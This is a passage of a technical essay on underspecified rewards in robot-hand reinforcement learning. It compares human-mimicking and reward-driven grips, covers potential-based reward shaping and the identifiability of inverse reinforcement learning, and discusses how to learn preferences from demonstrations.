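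Andrychowicz and colleagues trained five policies with different kinds of variation and ran each ten times on the physical hand.

| Variation during training | Median turns in a row | Best trial |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 13 | 50 |
| All except sensor noise | 8.5 | 45 |
| All except motor slack, delays, random pushes and similar effects | 2 | 16 |
| All except varied physics | 2 | 7 |
| None | 0 | 6 |

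Varied physics made the policy more robust, but a firmer grip may not be the only reason. The policy had a memory, so it could detect the properties of the current block and adapt to them. After five seconds, the contents of its memory could be used to predict, correctly in 80% of cases, whether the block was larger or smaller than average. A policy without memory achieved a median of only 3.5 turns. The researchers also did not describe the grips of hands trained without varied physics, so it is unclear whether those grips looked any less human.

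This kind of robustness takes a lot of practice. The policy needed about three years of simulated experience to learn the task with fixed physics, and about 100 years with everything varied. The 100 years is nearly 9,000 times the 98 hours that the 2017 Adroit hand needed to learn to carry a ball from a shaped reward. The Adroit hand failed to learn from many different balls without demonstrations, perhaps partly because it practiced so little. Human demonstrations can save much of that practice, even if they don't show the best way to move.

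Variation also protects only against problems the engineer anticipates. The physical hand never managed more than a few turns in a row with a sphere, perhaps because the researchers had not varied how objects roll. One of the screwdriver policies Feng and colleagues tested usually failed on a real hand, even though they had varied friction in training.

### Moving tools without copying fingers

*SimToolReal* extends the case to tools. The researchers trained a single policy for a 22-joint Sharpa hand on a robot arm. In simulation, the hand practiced picking up thousands of random shapes, each a handle joined to a head, and moving each one through a series of random positions. The simulator pushed and twisted the objects at random to encourage firm grips.

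To give the robot a real task, a person films themselves using the tool. A program extracts the tool's path and ignores the fingers, and the robot moves its own tool along the same path. A user also clicks a few points to mark the handle. People therefore specify where the policy should hold the tool and where to move it, but not how to arrange the fingers.

The researchers ran 120 trials on the physical robot, with 12 tools that the policy had not trained on. They scored each trial by the share of positions on the path that the tool reached to within 2 cm. Their results for individual trials give these totals:

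| Tool | Average share of path completed | Trials that completed the path |
|---|---|---|
| Eraser | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| Hammer | 89% | 13 of 20 |
| Marker | 79% | 14 of 20 |
| Spatula | 76% | 9 of 20 |
| Brush | 74% | 10 of 20 |
| Screwdriver | 58% | 4 of 20 |
| All | 79% | 70 of 120 |

This result is impressive for tools the hand had never held. The most common cause of failure was the camera system losing track of the tool, which is unrelated to the grip. About a third of the failures were dropped tools.

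However, the score measures only where the tool went, so a hammer could score well without driving a nail. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that the tool will do its job, especially when the task involves large forces. One of the two hammers was a 3D-printed model that weighed 36 grams, less than a golf ball. The robot completed an average of 98% of the path with it, but only 81% with a 331-gram mallet.

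*SimToolReal* also compares its policy with retargeted human motion on two versions of a sweeping task. The policy completed 98% and 83% of the path, while retargeting completed 0% and 8%. The retargeted version only replayed estimated hand positions, with no training to correct them, and other experiments had already shown that uncorrected retargeting rarely keeps hold of an object. The comparison shows the value of practice with contact forces. It is little evidence against human motion, because a policy can also get that practice while following a person's grip.

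The training setup also constrained finger motion somewhat. The reward includes a small penalty on joint speed to reduce wear on the hardware. If all 22 hand joints turned at 10 radians per second throughout a 600-step episode, the hand would lose about 400 points, while a single target is worth 1,000. The engineers also reduced how far the fingers could move sideways so that they would not damage one another.

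That limit may have mattered, because the policy with the slippery grip in Gupta and colleagues' experiments had the full range. They examined only one such policy, but the result suggests that *SimToolReal*'s reward alone does not reliably produce a good grip.

### Why tools favor human grips

A grip can be good enough to move an object but not to use it. *OpenDexGrasp* (2026) calls a grasp functional if it lets the hand use the object for its intended purpose, such as pouring from a bottle or cutting with a knife, and non-functional if it only secures the object for lifting, moving or handing over.

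A hand that holds a hammer by its head can bring the hammer to any target position, so a reward for moving the hammer doesn't penalize this grip. But the grip makes strikes weaker. If the wrist turns at 10 radians per second, a hammer head 25 cm from the wrist joint moves at 2.5 meters per second, while a head held in the palm, 5 cm from the joint, moves at 0.5 meters per second. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so the head at the end of the handle carries 25 times as much.

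Other tools need a finger in a particular place. *UniFucGrasp* (2025) uses knowledge of the human hand to plan grasps for several robot hands. It places the index finger on the button of a drill or the trigger of a spray bottle, with success rates of about 63% and 64%. The paper attributes this accuracy to the human model. The makers of both tools evidently expected people to use an index finger. But the drill would run just as well if the middle finger pressed the button, and on some robot hands that finger might reach it more easily.

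An engineer who knows what a tool requires can also optimize the grasp for that function. Hammering and sawing twist the tool in the hand, so *Grasp to Act* (2026) estimates the forces and torques of the whole movement and searches for a grasp that remains stable under them. It then adjusts the grasp as the robot works. The method takes the motion of the tool from human demonstrations, but it selects a grasp for its stability rather than its resemblance to a human one.

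The case for copying people is therefore strongest when nobody has worked out what the next step requires. A human grip already suits the blow, twist or button press that follows, so the engineer doesn't have to specify those requirements.

### AdaDex: one policy and two rewards

AdaDex, the system in *Learning Adaptable Dexterous Skills via Hybrid Dexterous Mimicking*, starts from a few seconds of recorded human motion. A single policy learns the human grip in tracking environments and adapts to new nail positions in generalization environments.

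In the tracking environments, the hand has to reproduce the recording, and an attempt ends as soon as the hand or object strays too far from it. The main part of the reward is:

$$r^{\text{track}} = 10e^{-80d_o} + 5e^{-3\theta_o} + e^{-40d_w} + 6e^{-\theta_w} + r^{\text{fingers}} + r^{\text{contact}}$$

Here d is a distance and θ an angle from the recorded pose, and o stands for the object and w for the wrist. The last two terms reward matching the person's finger positions and fingertip contacts. Smaller terms reward matching speeds and low power, and penalize abrupt commands.

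In the generalization environments, the program moves the starting positions and targets, sometimes far from the recording. The reward there is much simpler:

$$r^{\text{gen}} = 20\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{target reached}] + 50\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{last target reached}] + 2e^{-40d_w} + e^{-3\theta_w}$$

(The paper's text also mentions terms for effort and smoothness here, but its list of weights sets them to zero.)

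This reward has no finger term, but it guides the wrist. The program shifts the wrist's target along with the object's, so a hand that grabbed the hammer by its head would have its wrist far from the target. If the wrist were 25 cm off, the wrist-distance term would fall from 2 points to almost zero. The reward therefore discourages the worst grips even before the recorded finger motion is used.

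Training begins with tracking alone, then splits the environments evenly between tracking and reaching new targets. The same network controls the hand in both tasks. The finger movements it learns from tracking also help it reach new targets, so further training is unlikely to eliminate them.

The researchers tested AdaDex on 12 objects with a simulated, free-floating, human-shaped hand. They trained a separate policy for each object on one recording, then tested it on that recording, on two other recordings with the same object, and on random series of ten targets. They measured progress on a recording as the share that the policy completed before the object was more than 5 cm or 20 degrees off, and progress on the random targets as the share that the policy reached.

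| Training | Progress, trained motion | Progress, unseen motions | Progress, random targets | Reached all ten targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaDex | 96.7% | 80.0% | 51.8% | 27.1% |
| Tracking only | 97.5% | 31.8% | 14.5% | 0.5% |
| Targets only | 8.5% | 9.6% | 4.3% | 1.4% |
| *SimToolReal*, further trained on each object | 9.7% | 13.7% | 44.6% | 31.7% |

Practice with moved targets lowered performance on the trained motion by less than one percentage point and raised it on unseen motions by 48 points. Results varied widely between motions, but not nearly enough to explain a 48-point gain. A policy can evidently keep what it learned from a person without following the person's exact path.

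The policy trained only on targets shows why the recording helped. On the trained motions, its wrist stayed within about 4 cm of the recorded path on average, but the object was 34 cm from where it should have been. The policy had apparently learned to earn points for moving its wrist correctly, but not to handle the object. In this experiment, human finger motion made the task learnable, which matters more than making the result look natural.

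Such a task can also be learned without human finger motion. The *SimToolReal* policy, trained for much longer on many shapes with a reward for gradual progress, reached 44.6% of the random targets. AdaDex reached more targets overall but completed all ten less often. Both gaps are small compared with the variation between objects, so neither method did clearly better.

The comparison was also uneven. *SimToolReal*'s policy controlled its own hand on a robot arm, whereas AdaDex's hand floated freely. The *SimToolReal* policy had learned mainly from long, thin tools, but the test objects included an apple, a bowl and a teapot.

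*Learning Adaptable Dexterous Skills via Hybrid Dexterous Mimicking* claims that AdaDex moves naturally and that *SimToolReal* uses unnatural grasps that don't suit the objects' functions. The evidence is mainly pictures of selected motions, and nobody rated the motion or scored the finger postures. The researchers also measured how far each wrist was from the person's, but *SimToolReal* had received targets only for the object and wasn't directed to match the wrist. On unseen motions, AdaDex's wrist was on average 73 degrees from the recorded orientation, though attempts that had already failed may account for part of that.

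The evidence for the claim about function also consists of pictures, which show AdaDex hammering nails, pouring and sweeping in simulation, and handling several objects on a real robot. The paper gives no success rates for these demonstrations.

### Choosing what to copy

AdaDex copies finger positions, contacts and the object's path. Other methods copy fewer of these, partly because a robot hand cannot always reproduce them all. *Generating Robot Hands from Human Demonstrations* (2026) notes that human hands are mechanically more complex than practical robot hands, which must also be affordable, robust and reasonably small. It uses recordings of human motion to design simple two-fingered hands for particular tasks. These hands can't move like a person's, but they may still produce the same result.

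*Robots Need More than VLA and World Models* (2026) argues that the result is the right thing to copy. Its condition for a good transfer from person to robot is:

$$\Delta_g(s, a^{\text{robot}}) \approx \Delta_g(s, u^{\text{human}})$$

Δ is the change in the world that matters for the goal g, starting from state s, and a and u are the robot's and the person's actions. When someone pours tea, Δ is the tea ending up in the cup, and the position of their little finger is not part of it.

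Deciding which changes matter is difficult. The grip on the head passes the test if the engineer counts only the hammer's position, but probably fails if they include the nail. *DONIC* (2026), which trains pairs of hands, similarly notes that an object's motion does not determine how the hands should hold it. Its reward therefore covers both the object's motion and the person's hand pose throughout, and adds a contact term whenever the recording indicates fingertip contact.

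Copying where the human hand touches the object is often a good compromise. *Morphometric Imitation* (Sadjadpour, He et al., 2026) stretches a model of the human hand until its palm and fingers have the robot's proportions, then adjusts its pose so that the same parts of the hand touch the object in the same places. On robot hands with three, four and five fingers, this preserved contacts better than five other retargeting methods. It also raised success in later training by up to 35 percentage points over the best of them.

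The final policies, run on a Sharpa hand, succeeded in 89.3% of 300 real trials on 30 objects. Most of these tasks ended once the hand had lifted the object, and every method in the comparison started from human motion. The results therefore show how to copy human motion well, but they don't show that a robot has to copy it.

Lum, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap*, copy much less. From a single video, they take the object's path and one hand pose, from just before the person moves the object. The robot's hand starts each practice attempt near that pose, and the reward depends only on how closely the object follows its path:

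$$r_t = e^{-\alpha\, d(T^{\text{goal}}_t,\,T^{\text{obj}}_t)}$$

Here d combines errors in the object's position and orientation, and α sets how quickly the reward falls as these errors grow. The policy can depart from the human strategy whenever another one suits the robot better, but a similar strategy is still likely because the search begins from the starting pose.

On a physical arm with a four-fingered Allegro hand, this method outperformed replaying the demonstrated path by 55% and imitation learning by 68%. The tasks included pouring from a pitcher and putting a plate in a dish rack. The policy also moved the fingers in five coordinated patterns instead of controlling 16 joints separately, which rules out many odd postures.

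### What human-likeness stands in for

For hammers, drills and knives, a human-like grip is mainly a proxy for function. An engineer who wants a robot to drive nails could measure directly whether the nail goes into the wood, and a strange grip that drives it in meets the requirement. Copying a person is still a sensible shortcut when success at the task is hard to simulate or comes long after the grasp.

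For turning a block or moving a mug, human likeness serves as a proxy for robustness. Human grips usually use several fingers and the fingertip pads, which leaves room for error on a robot hand too. But the OpenAI hand became robust through varied practice, and its preference for the little finger suggests that the most dependable grip for a robot can differ from a person's. Trials on real hardware with different objects are a better measure of robustness than human likeness.

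Human-likeness is a worse proxy for **safety**. The OpenAI hand used many human grasps but still broke often enough that Andrychowicz and colleagues called breakages one of their main challenges. The joint that tilts the wrist up and down broke most often, probably because it carried the most weight. The hand also dropped the block most often by tilting the wrist down.

The researchers therefore trained another policy with that joint locked. In simulation, it did about as well as the original. On the physical robot, the median rose from 13 turns to 28.5, and the new policy seemed to handle the block more deliberately. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the two sets of trials were run at different times, and repairs may have changed the robot in between. Still, the hand apparently did better without the wrist tilt that people use freely. Engineers can protect a robot more directly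 by limiting its joints and forces. *SimToolReal*, for instance, ended any practice attempt in which the force on the table exceeded 100 newtons.

Human-likeness is a goal in itself only when the concern is **appearance**. Viewers in the study by Christen and colleagues strongly preferred a hand clap that followed a human recording, even though a more direct movement also reached the other person's hand. A robot that hands tools to people may also need to move in ways they can anticipate, which its success rate does not measure. A robot that sorts parts alone behind a safety fence has much less reason to move like a person.

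## What do these results show about underspecified rewards?

Adding a term to the reward is only sometimes the right way to correct a robot hand's odd motion, because the same motion can have different causes. The reward may give the odd motion the same return as a natural one, or a higher return. Or the natural motion may have the higher return, but training settled on the first motion that worked and never found the natural one. This can happen even under a perfect reward.

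Unwanted behavior caused by a wrong reward is easy to confuse with behavior caused by incomplete learning. In *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a program learned to move through a small simulated world that contained pits. It headed for a pit whether the reward for falling in was 5 points or 20. An exact calculation of the best policy showed that a pit is the best destination only when the reward is above about 7.8 points. The reward was therefore wrong at 20 points, but at 5 points the program had not learned enough to pass up a convenient shortcut. The tool's designers say they first mistook the 5-point case for a fault in the reward.

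### Telling the explanations apart

A hand with 30 joints has too many states for an exact calculation, so researchers have to separate the causes by experiment. The table lists the expected result of each experiment.

| Experiment | Tie | Wrong ranking | Unfinished search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score a natural motion with the same reward | Same return as the odd motion | Lower return | Higher return |
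| Train again from other random starts | Motions differ, returns match | Similar odd motions keep appearing | Motions and returns both differ |
| Start from the natural motion and train on the reward alone | Motion stays natural or drifts slowly | Motion turns odd | Motion stays natural |

The first experiment is the easiest to run because it requires no training. The Adroit recordings contain the joint angles and object positions that the reward formula uses, so a program could score them directly. Rajeswaran and colleagues did not report what return a human demonstration earns under the shaped reward, and they did not compare the motions of separate training runs.

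People worked slowly in virtual reality, and the relocate reward favors speed, so a fair test would score the human grip replayed at the trained policy's pace.

### An example with three grasps

Suppose a robot hand can carry a ball by curling its fingers around it as a person would, wedging it between thumb and little finger, or snatching it at high speed. The returns and efforts below are invented, and each penalty column shows the return minus the effort multiplied by a weight w.

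| Grasp | Return | Effort | With w = 0.05 | With w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curled | 100 | 20 | 99 | 96 |
| Wedge | 100 | 30 | 98.5 | 94 |
| Snatch | 104 | 60 | 101 | 92 |

The reward alone ranks the curled grasp and the wedge equally, and the snatch above both. The grasp a hand learns also depends on where it starts. A hand that learns the wedge first will probably keep it, because changing to the curled grasp would require passing through grips that drop the ball.

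The small penalty breaks the tie, but the snatch still ranks first. The curled grasp overtakes it only when w exceeds 0.1. Even then, the penalty selects the grasp with the least effort, which happens to be the human one in this example. If the wedge's effort were 15, any penalty would favor the wedge.

The larger penalty gives the ranking the engineer wants, but it may prevent the hand from learning at all. Suppose that early in training the hand succeeds in one attempt out of 20 and spends an effort of 60 on each. Its average return is 5 − 60w, which is −7 at the larger weight. Staying still scores zero, so training would teach the hand to do that. Trying scores better than staying still only if w is below about 0.083, but the curled grasp scores higher than its rival only if w is above 0.1. No fixed weight meets both conditions here, although an engineer could start with no penalty and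 add it later.

As a simplification, suppose the demonstrations add a bonus to the curled grasp's score. (In DAPG, they influence the policy's updates and don't change the return.) The bonus starts at 10 points and shrinks by 5% per round, and there is no effort penalty. The curled grasp starts with 110 points and the snatch with 104, and the demonstrations also mean the hand doesn't have to discover the curled grasp by chance. After 18 rounds the bonus is below 4 points, and the snatch ranks first again.

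After the demonstration's influence fades, the wedge still earns no more than the curled grasp, so the reward doesn't favor switching to it. But if closing the fingers slightly faster gains a fraction of a point each time, training can gradually move the hand from the curled grasp to the snatch. A fading demonstration can therefore shorten a search and permanently decide between grasps that earn equal reward, but if the reward ranks a worse grasp higher, the demonstration only postpones the effects.

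### Which explanation fits which finding

Few of the robot hand experiments reported returns for both natural and odd motions. The classification below uses success rates as a rough substitute, so it is provisional.

| Finding | Best fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Raised finger while carrying the ball | Tie | No reward term depends on the finger joints |
| Odd grips on the hammer | Tie | The reward penalizes speed but not the grip |
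| Door opened by friction, without a grasp | Tie | Success of 69%, against 65% with a grasp |
| Flailing fingers while turning a knob | Tie | Success equal to that of the calmer policy |
| Jerky humanoid without smoothness penalties | Wrong ranking | Success on unfamiliar motions rose as the jerk did |
| Tool held against the backs of the fingers | Unfinished search | Different exploration led to a better grip and a higher score |
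| Mug pushed upright | Unfinished search | Success of 34% in simulation, against 51% with demonstrations |
| Hand that never touched the block | Unfinished search | A gentle press earned more |

The cause of the odd wrist motion at the door latch is harder to identify. Two wrist motions that open the door equally fast would receive the same reward, so the reward may not have favored a more natural one. But training may also have settled on the first motion that released the latch, even if another would have received a higher reward.

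DDPG failed on all four Adroit tasks, but natural policy gradient learned them from the same shaped rewards, so the rewards did allow success. DDPG's failure is a clear example of a search that did not find an available solution, though not of unnatural motion.

The hand that never touched the block learned to press it gently once the researchers added a bonus for curiosity. *Trajectory First* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a robot had to press a button under a greatly increased penalty for collisions. Policies trained with a standard method for learning a variety of policies avoided the button and earned almost nothing. When the researchers first searched for whole trajectories and started training from those, all the policies pressed the button and earned much more. Pressing the button was therefore worth the penalty, although the idle robot's behavior might have suggested otherwise.

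The comparison of grips by Gupta and colleagues is close to a controlled test for finger motion, since only the random variations differed. The hand with the more human grip also reached more targets, so training with independent noise had missed a better grip. An extra reward term might have helped the hand find that grip, but it was not strictly necessary.

### Equal scores in training, different behavior afterward

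Ties also occur outside robotics. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied programs that learn to predict labels, such as a diagnosis from a medical scan. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score about equally well on examples held out from training. Such models can still behave very differently in use.

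D'Amour and colleagues test for underspecification by training the same system several times, changing only an arbitrary choice such as the random seed. They then stress-test the models, for example on blurred images or on patients from a particular group. If the training data favor a bad shortcut, all the models should fail in much the same way. If the process is underspecified, the models will score similarly on held-out data but differ on the stress tests. D'Amour and colleagues found such differences in systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language and patient records.

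For a robot hand, the return in the training simulator corresponds to the held-out score, and a heavier ball, a real table or a human viewer can serve as the stress test. The two screwdriver policies that Feng and colleagues compared did equally well in simulation but very differently on the real hand, which fits the pattern. The comparison was not a pure test, because the policies followed different base motions and so differed in more than a random seed.

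The ball-carrying policies that failed with balls of other masses and sizes may be another example. A delicate grip and a firm one get the same return if the training ball never changes. To confirm this, someone would have to train several policies on the original ball and check whether some can also carry the others.

D'Amour and colleagues point out that requiring a model to have the right structure need not lower its ordinary score, because models with that structure may already be among the top scorers. Similarly, steering a robot hand toward a human grip may not reduce task performance if that grip ties with others for the highest return. If the reward ranks an odd grip higher, choosing the human grip lowers the return.

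### Shaping that cannot break a tie

Engineers add shaped terms to help training along, and they would like to do so without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of reward that guarantees this. The engineer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

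$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 by which the program multiplies rewards for each step of delay. Over T steps, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The intermediate potentials cancel. If the final state has a potential of zero, or the task continues forever and the potentials are bounded, only the starting potential remains. The extra reward is then the same for every policy that starts in the same state.

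Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the danger of shaping rewards that are not based on a potential. In the example, a bicycle loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at its goal. If it earns 3 extra points for each step toward the goal, a step forward and a step back gain 1 point in total, so it can collect points forever without arriving. With a potential, the step back loses the 3 extra points, and riding back and forth loses 2 points, as it would without the extra reward. The problem arose in practice in 1998, when a simulated bicycle rewarded for driving toward its goal rode in circles around the starting point.

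The theorem is usually stated for the best policies, but Klassen notes that the shift applies to every policy. This holds even though the Adroit tasks start from random layouts. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), every policy's expected return then changes by the same amount, the average potential of the starting states. Shaping therefore can't separate two grasps that had equal expected returns, even if the potential is a detailed measure of how human the fingers look, because the hand later loses any shaping reward it gained.

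Such a potential could still be useful because it changes what the hand experiences during training. For example, if curling the fingers brings a small reward, the hand will try curled grips earlier and may keep one. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirms that the choice of potential affects the speed of learning, even though it doesn't change how the policies rank. Potential-based shaping can therefore help when training hasn't yet found the best policy. If several policies are tied for best, the engineer has to add a term that changes the objective to favor one of them.

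The theorem also has a narrow converse. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the potential-based form is necessary only if the engineer wants the guarantee without assuming anything about the task's rewards or physics. A term without that form may still leave the best policy of a particular task unchanged.

### Do the Adroit rewards have this form?

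The relocate reward is not potential-based, because it subtracts the distance from ball to target at every step instead of rewarding the reduction in that distance. A potential-based term with γ close to 1 would add about 0.135 points for carrying the ball from 30 cm to 3 cm away, regardless of route or time. The actual term subtracts 1.5 points for a carry at an average distance of 15 cm if it takes 20 steps, and 3 points if it takes 40. The bonuses of 10 and 20 points also recur at every step and are never deducted later.

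These terms can therefore change which policy is best, for example by rewarding speed. But converting them to potentials would not entirely remove the incentive to be fast. The Farama Foundation documents a sparse version of the task that gives 10 points for each step at the target and subtracts 0.1 for every other step, so arriving ten steps sooner is worth 101 points. Potential-based shaping would preserve this advantage along with everything else in the sparse reward.

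A small departure from the proper form can make it better for a robot never to finish its task. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), on rewards for precise robot tasks, considers a reward equal to the increase in progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without the discount factor. Suppose a robot has reached a progress of 0.9, and its one attempt to finish succeeds half the time. Success adds 0.1 and failure loses 0.9, so the attempt lowers the return by 0.4 on average, while waiting leaves it unchanged.

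The proper form penalizes waiting. With γ = 0.99, the robot loses 0.009 points for each step it waits, and the discounted losses add up to 0.9 if it waits forever. If the robot also earns 1 point for completing the task, and both outcomes of the attempt end with zero potential, the attempt has an average return of −0.4. The attempt is now better than waiting by 0.5 points, the same margin as under the completion reward alone.

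### Why more terms need not specify more

All six terms of the relocate reward depend on the same three points in space. An engineer could add 60 more terms based on those points, and any two hands that moved their palms and balls identically would still earn the same reward. How well a reward specifies the motion depends on how many different quantities it includes and how much weight each carries, rather than on how many terms it has.

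The extra detail still helps the search, even if it adds no information about the manner of the motion.

Adding detail to a reward sometimes makes it a worse specification of the task. In the version of the pen task that the Farama Foundation documents, an episode ends as soon as the pen matches its target, unlike in the other three tasks. Holding the pen just short of a match earns about 10.9 points per step, mostly from a bonus for being close. Completing the match earns about 61 points if both bonuses count, and then the rewards stop. Six steps of holding the pen near the target therefore earn more than completing the match, and a full episode of it could earn almost 2,200 points.

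If the software follows its documentation, this ranking is wrong, mostly because of a term meant as guidance. The 2017 hands still learned to match the target, perhaps because their version of the task ended differently or because training never found the behavior with the higher reward.

*The Policy Cliff* (2025) analyzes the same problem for language models, where several ways of answering can be equally good under the training reward. It treats the true reward as the training reward plus a missing part, and shows that a policy can be optimal for the training reward but not for the true one. Adding a term to the training reward can break ties between policies, but this helps only if the term measures the missing part. An engineer who could name everything missing would probably have included it from the start.

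### Can behavior reveal the missing terms?

People evidently have preferences about grips, even if they can't write them down. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover a person's reward from their behavior, so an engineer might hope to use it to fill the gaps in a handwritten reward.

Many rewards fit the same behavior. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a simple example in which every action earns the same reward, so all behavior is optimal, including whatever the person did. Multiplying a reward by a positive number also doesn't change which behavior is optimal, and two quite different rewards can favor the same actions.

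Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much remains unknown. They assumed that people choose better actions more often but not always, and that an observer knows how often a person takes each action a in each state s. Every reward of the following form then fits:

$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

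Here π is the person's policy, λ sets how random their choices are, and P gives the probability of each next state. The function v can be any function. With 100 states and ten actions, the reward has 1,000 numbers. The action probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the policy determines 900 of these numbers and leaves 100 open, however long the observer watches.

The two terms with v have the form of potential-based shaping, averaged over the possible next states, so they don't affect the person's behavior. But this holds only under the physics P of the original situation. A robot hand has motors instead of muscles, and its proportions and friction are different, so a reward that explains a person's grip perfectly could favor a different grip on the robot.

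The remedy is to watch the person in more than one situation. Cao and colleagues proved that two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) addresses which situations to choose, since a laboratory can easily change an object's mass or friction but needs a skilled person for each demonstration. The method first tries every available situation, then selects the one that should reveal most about the parts of the reward still in doubt. It learned equally transferable rewards from as few as one-fifth of the demonstrations other methods needed.

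For a robot hand, this suggests recording people with light, heavy and slippery balls instead of making 25 recordings with one ball. The guarantees apply to rewards that are weighted sums of known features, so someone still has to list them. Villin and colleagues note that demonstrations contain no information about states the demonstrator cannot reach. For example, if a robot's thumb can bend further back than a person's, recordings of people cannot show whether it should bend that far.

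### Do demonstrations solve the problem?

Demonstrations supply preferences that nobody wrote down, and methods such as DAPG use them without recovering a reward. But demonstrations cover only the situations that people recorded. The ball-carrying hand succeeded less often when the ball could start in a wider area, and AdaDex needed separate practice with moved targets to use its human grip in new places. The further a situation is from the recordings, the more the hand depends on the reward, which can score different motions equally.

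Within the recordings, it is hard to know which details the person cared about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright every time but passes a laptop at varying distances. They may not mind how close the cup gets to the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. The researchers model the probability of a demonstration τ as

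$$P(\tau)\propto\exp\Bigl(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Bigr)$$

where φ is a feature such as the distance to the laptop, θ is how much the person cares about it, and β is how much attention they paid to it. Only the product of β and θ affects the data. If it is zero, the robot cannot tell whether the person was indifferent or inattentive.

Their method looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, tells the person which ones it is unsure about, and requests new demonstrations that take them into account. In a second paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the same researchers instead had the robot show two motions that differ in the uncertain feature and ask which is better. In simulations with a robot arm, this improved on the standard way of choosing such questions by up to 30.8% when few questions were asked. A user study also found improvements.

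Habits are the opposite problem, and comparing demonstrations does not reveal them. If everyone who carries a ball keeps the little finger curled beside the ring finger, its position hardly varies, so the method would treat it as something people control carefully. They may curl it only because the two fingers are hard to move separately. Behavior cloning would pass the habit on, even to a hand like OpenAI's, which relied on its little finger. Cloning leaves far fewer ties between motions than a shaped reward does, but it breaks some of them for no good reason.

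Preference questions could separate habits from requirements, for example by showing the same grip with the little finger curled and straight. For some questions, people would probably say it makes no difference. Viewers in the study by Ding and colleagues were unsure which hand looked more human in about half of their comparisons, and if people don't mind either motion, neither needs correcting. But the questions can cover only the features on the robot's list, which the researchers assume someone has already provided. If the list for the ball task contained only the palm, the ball and the target, no question would cover the raised middle finger.
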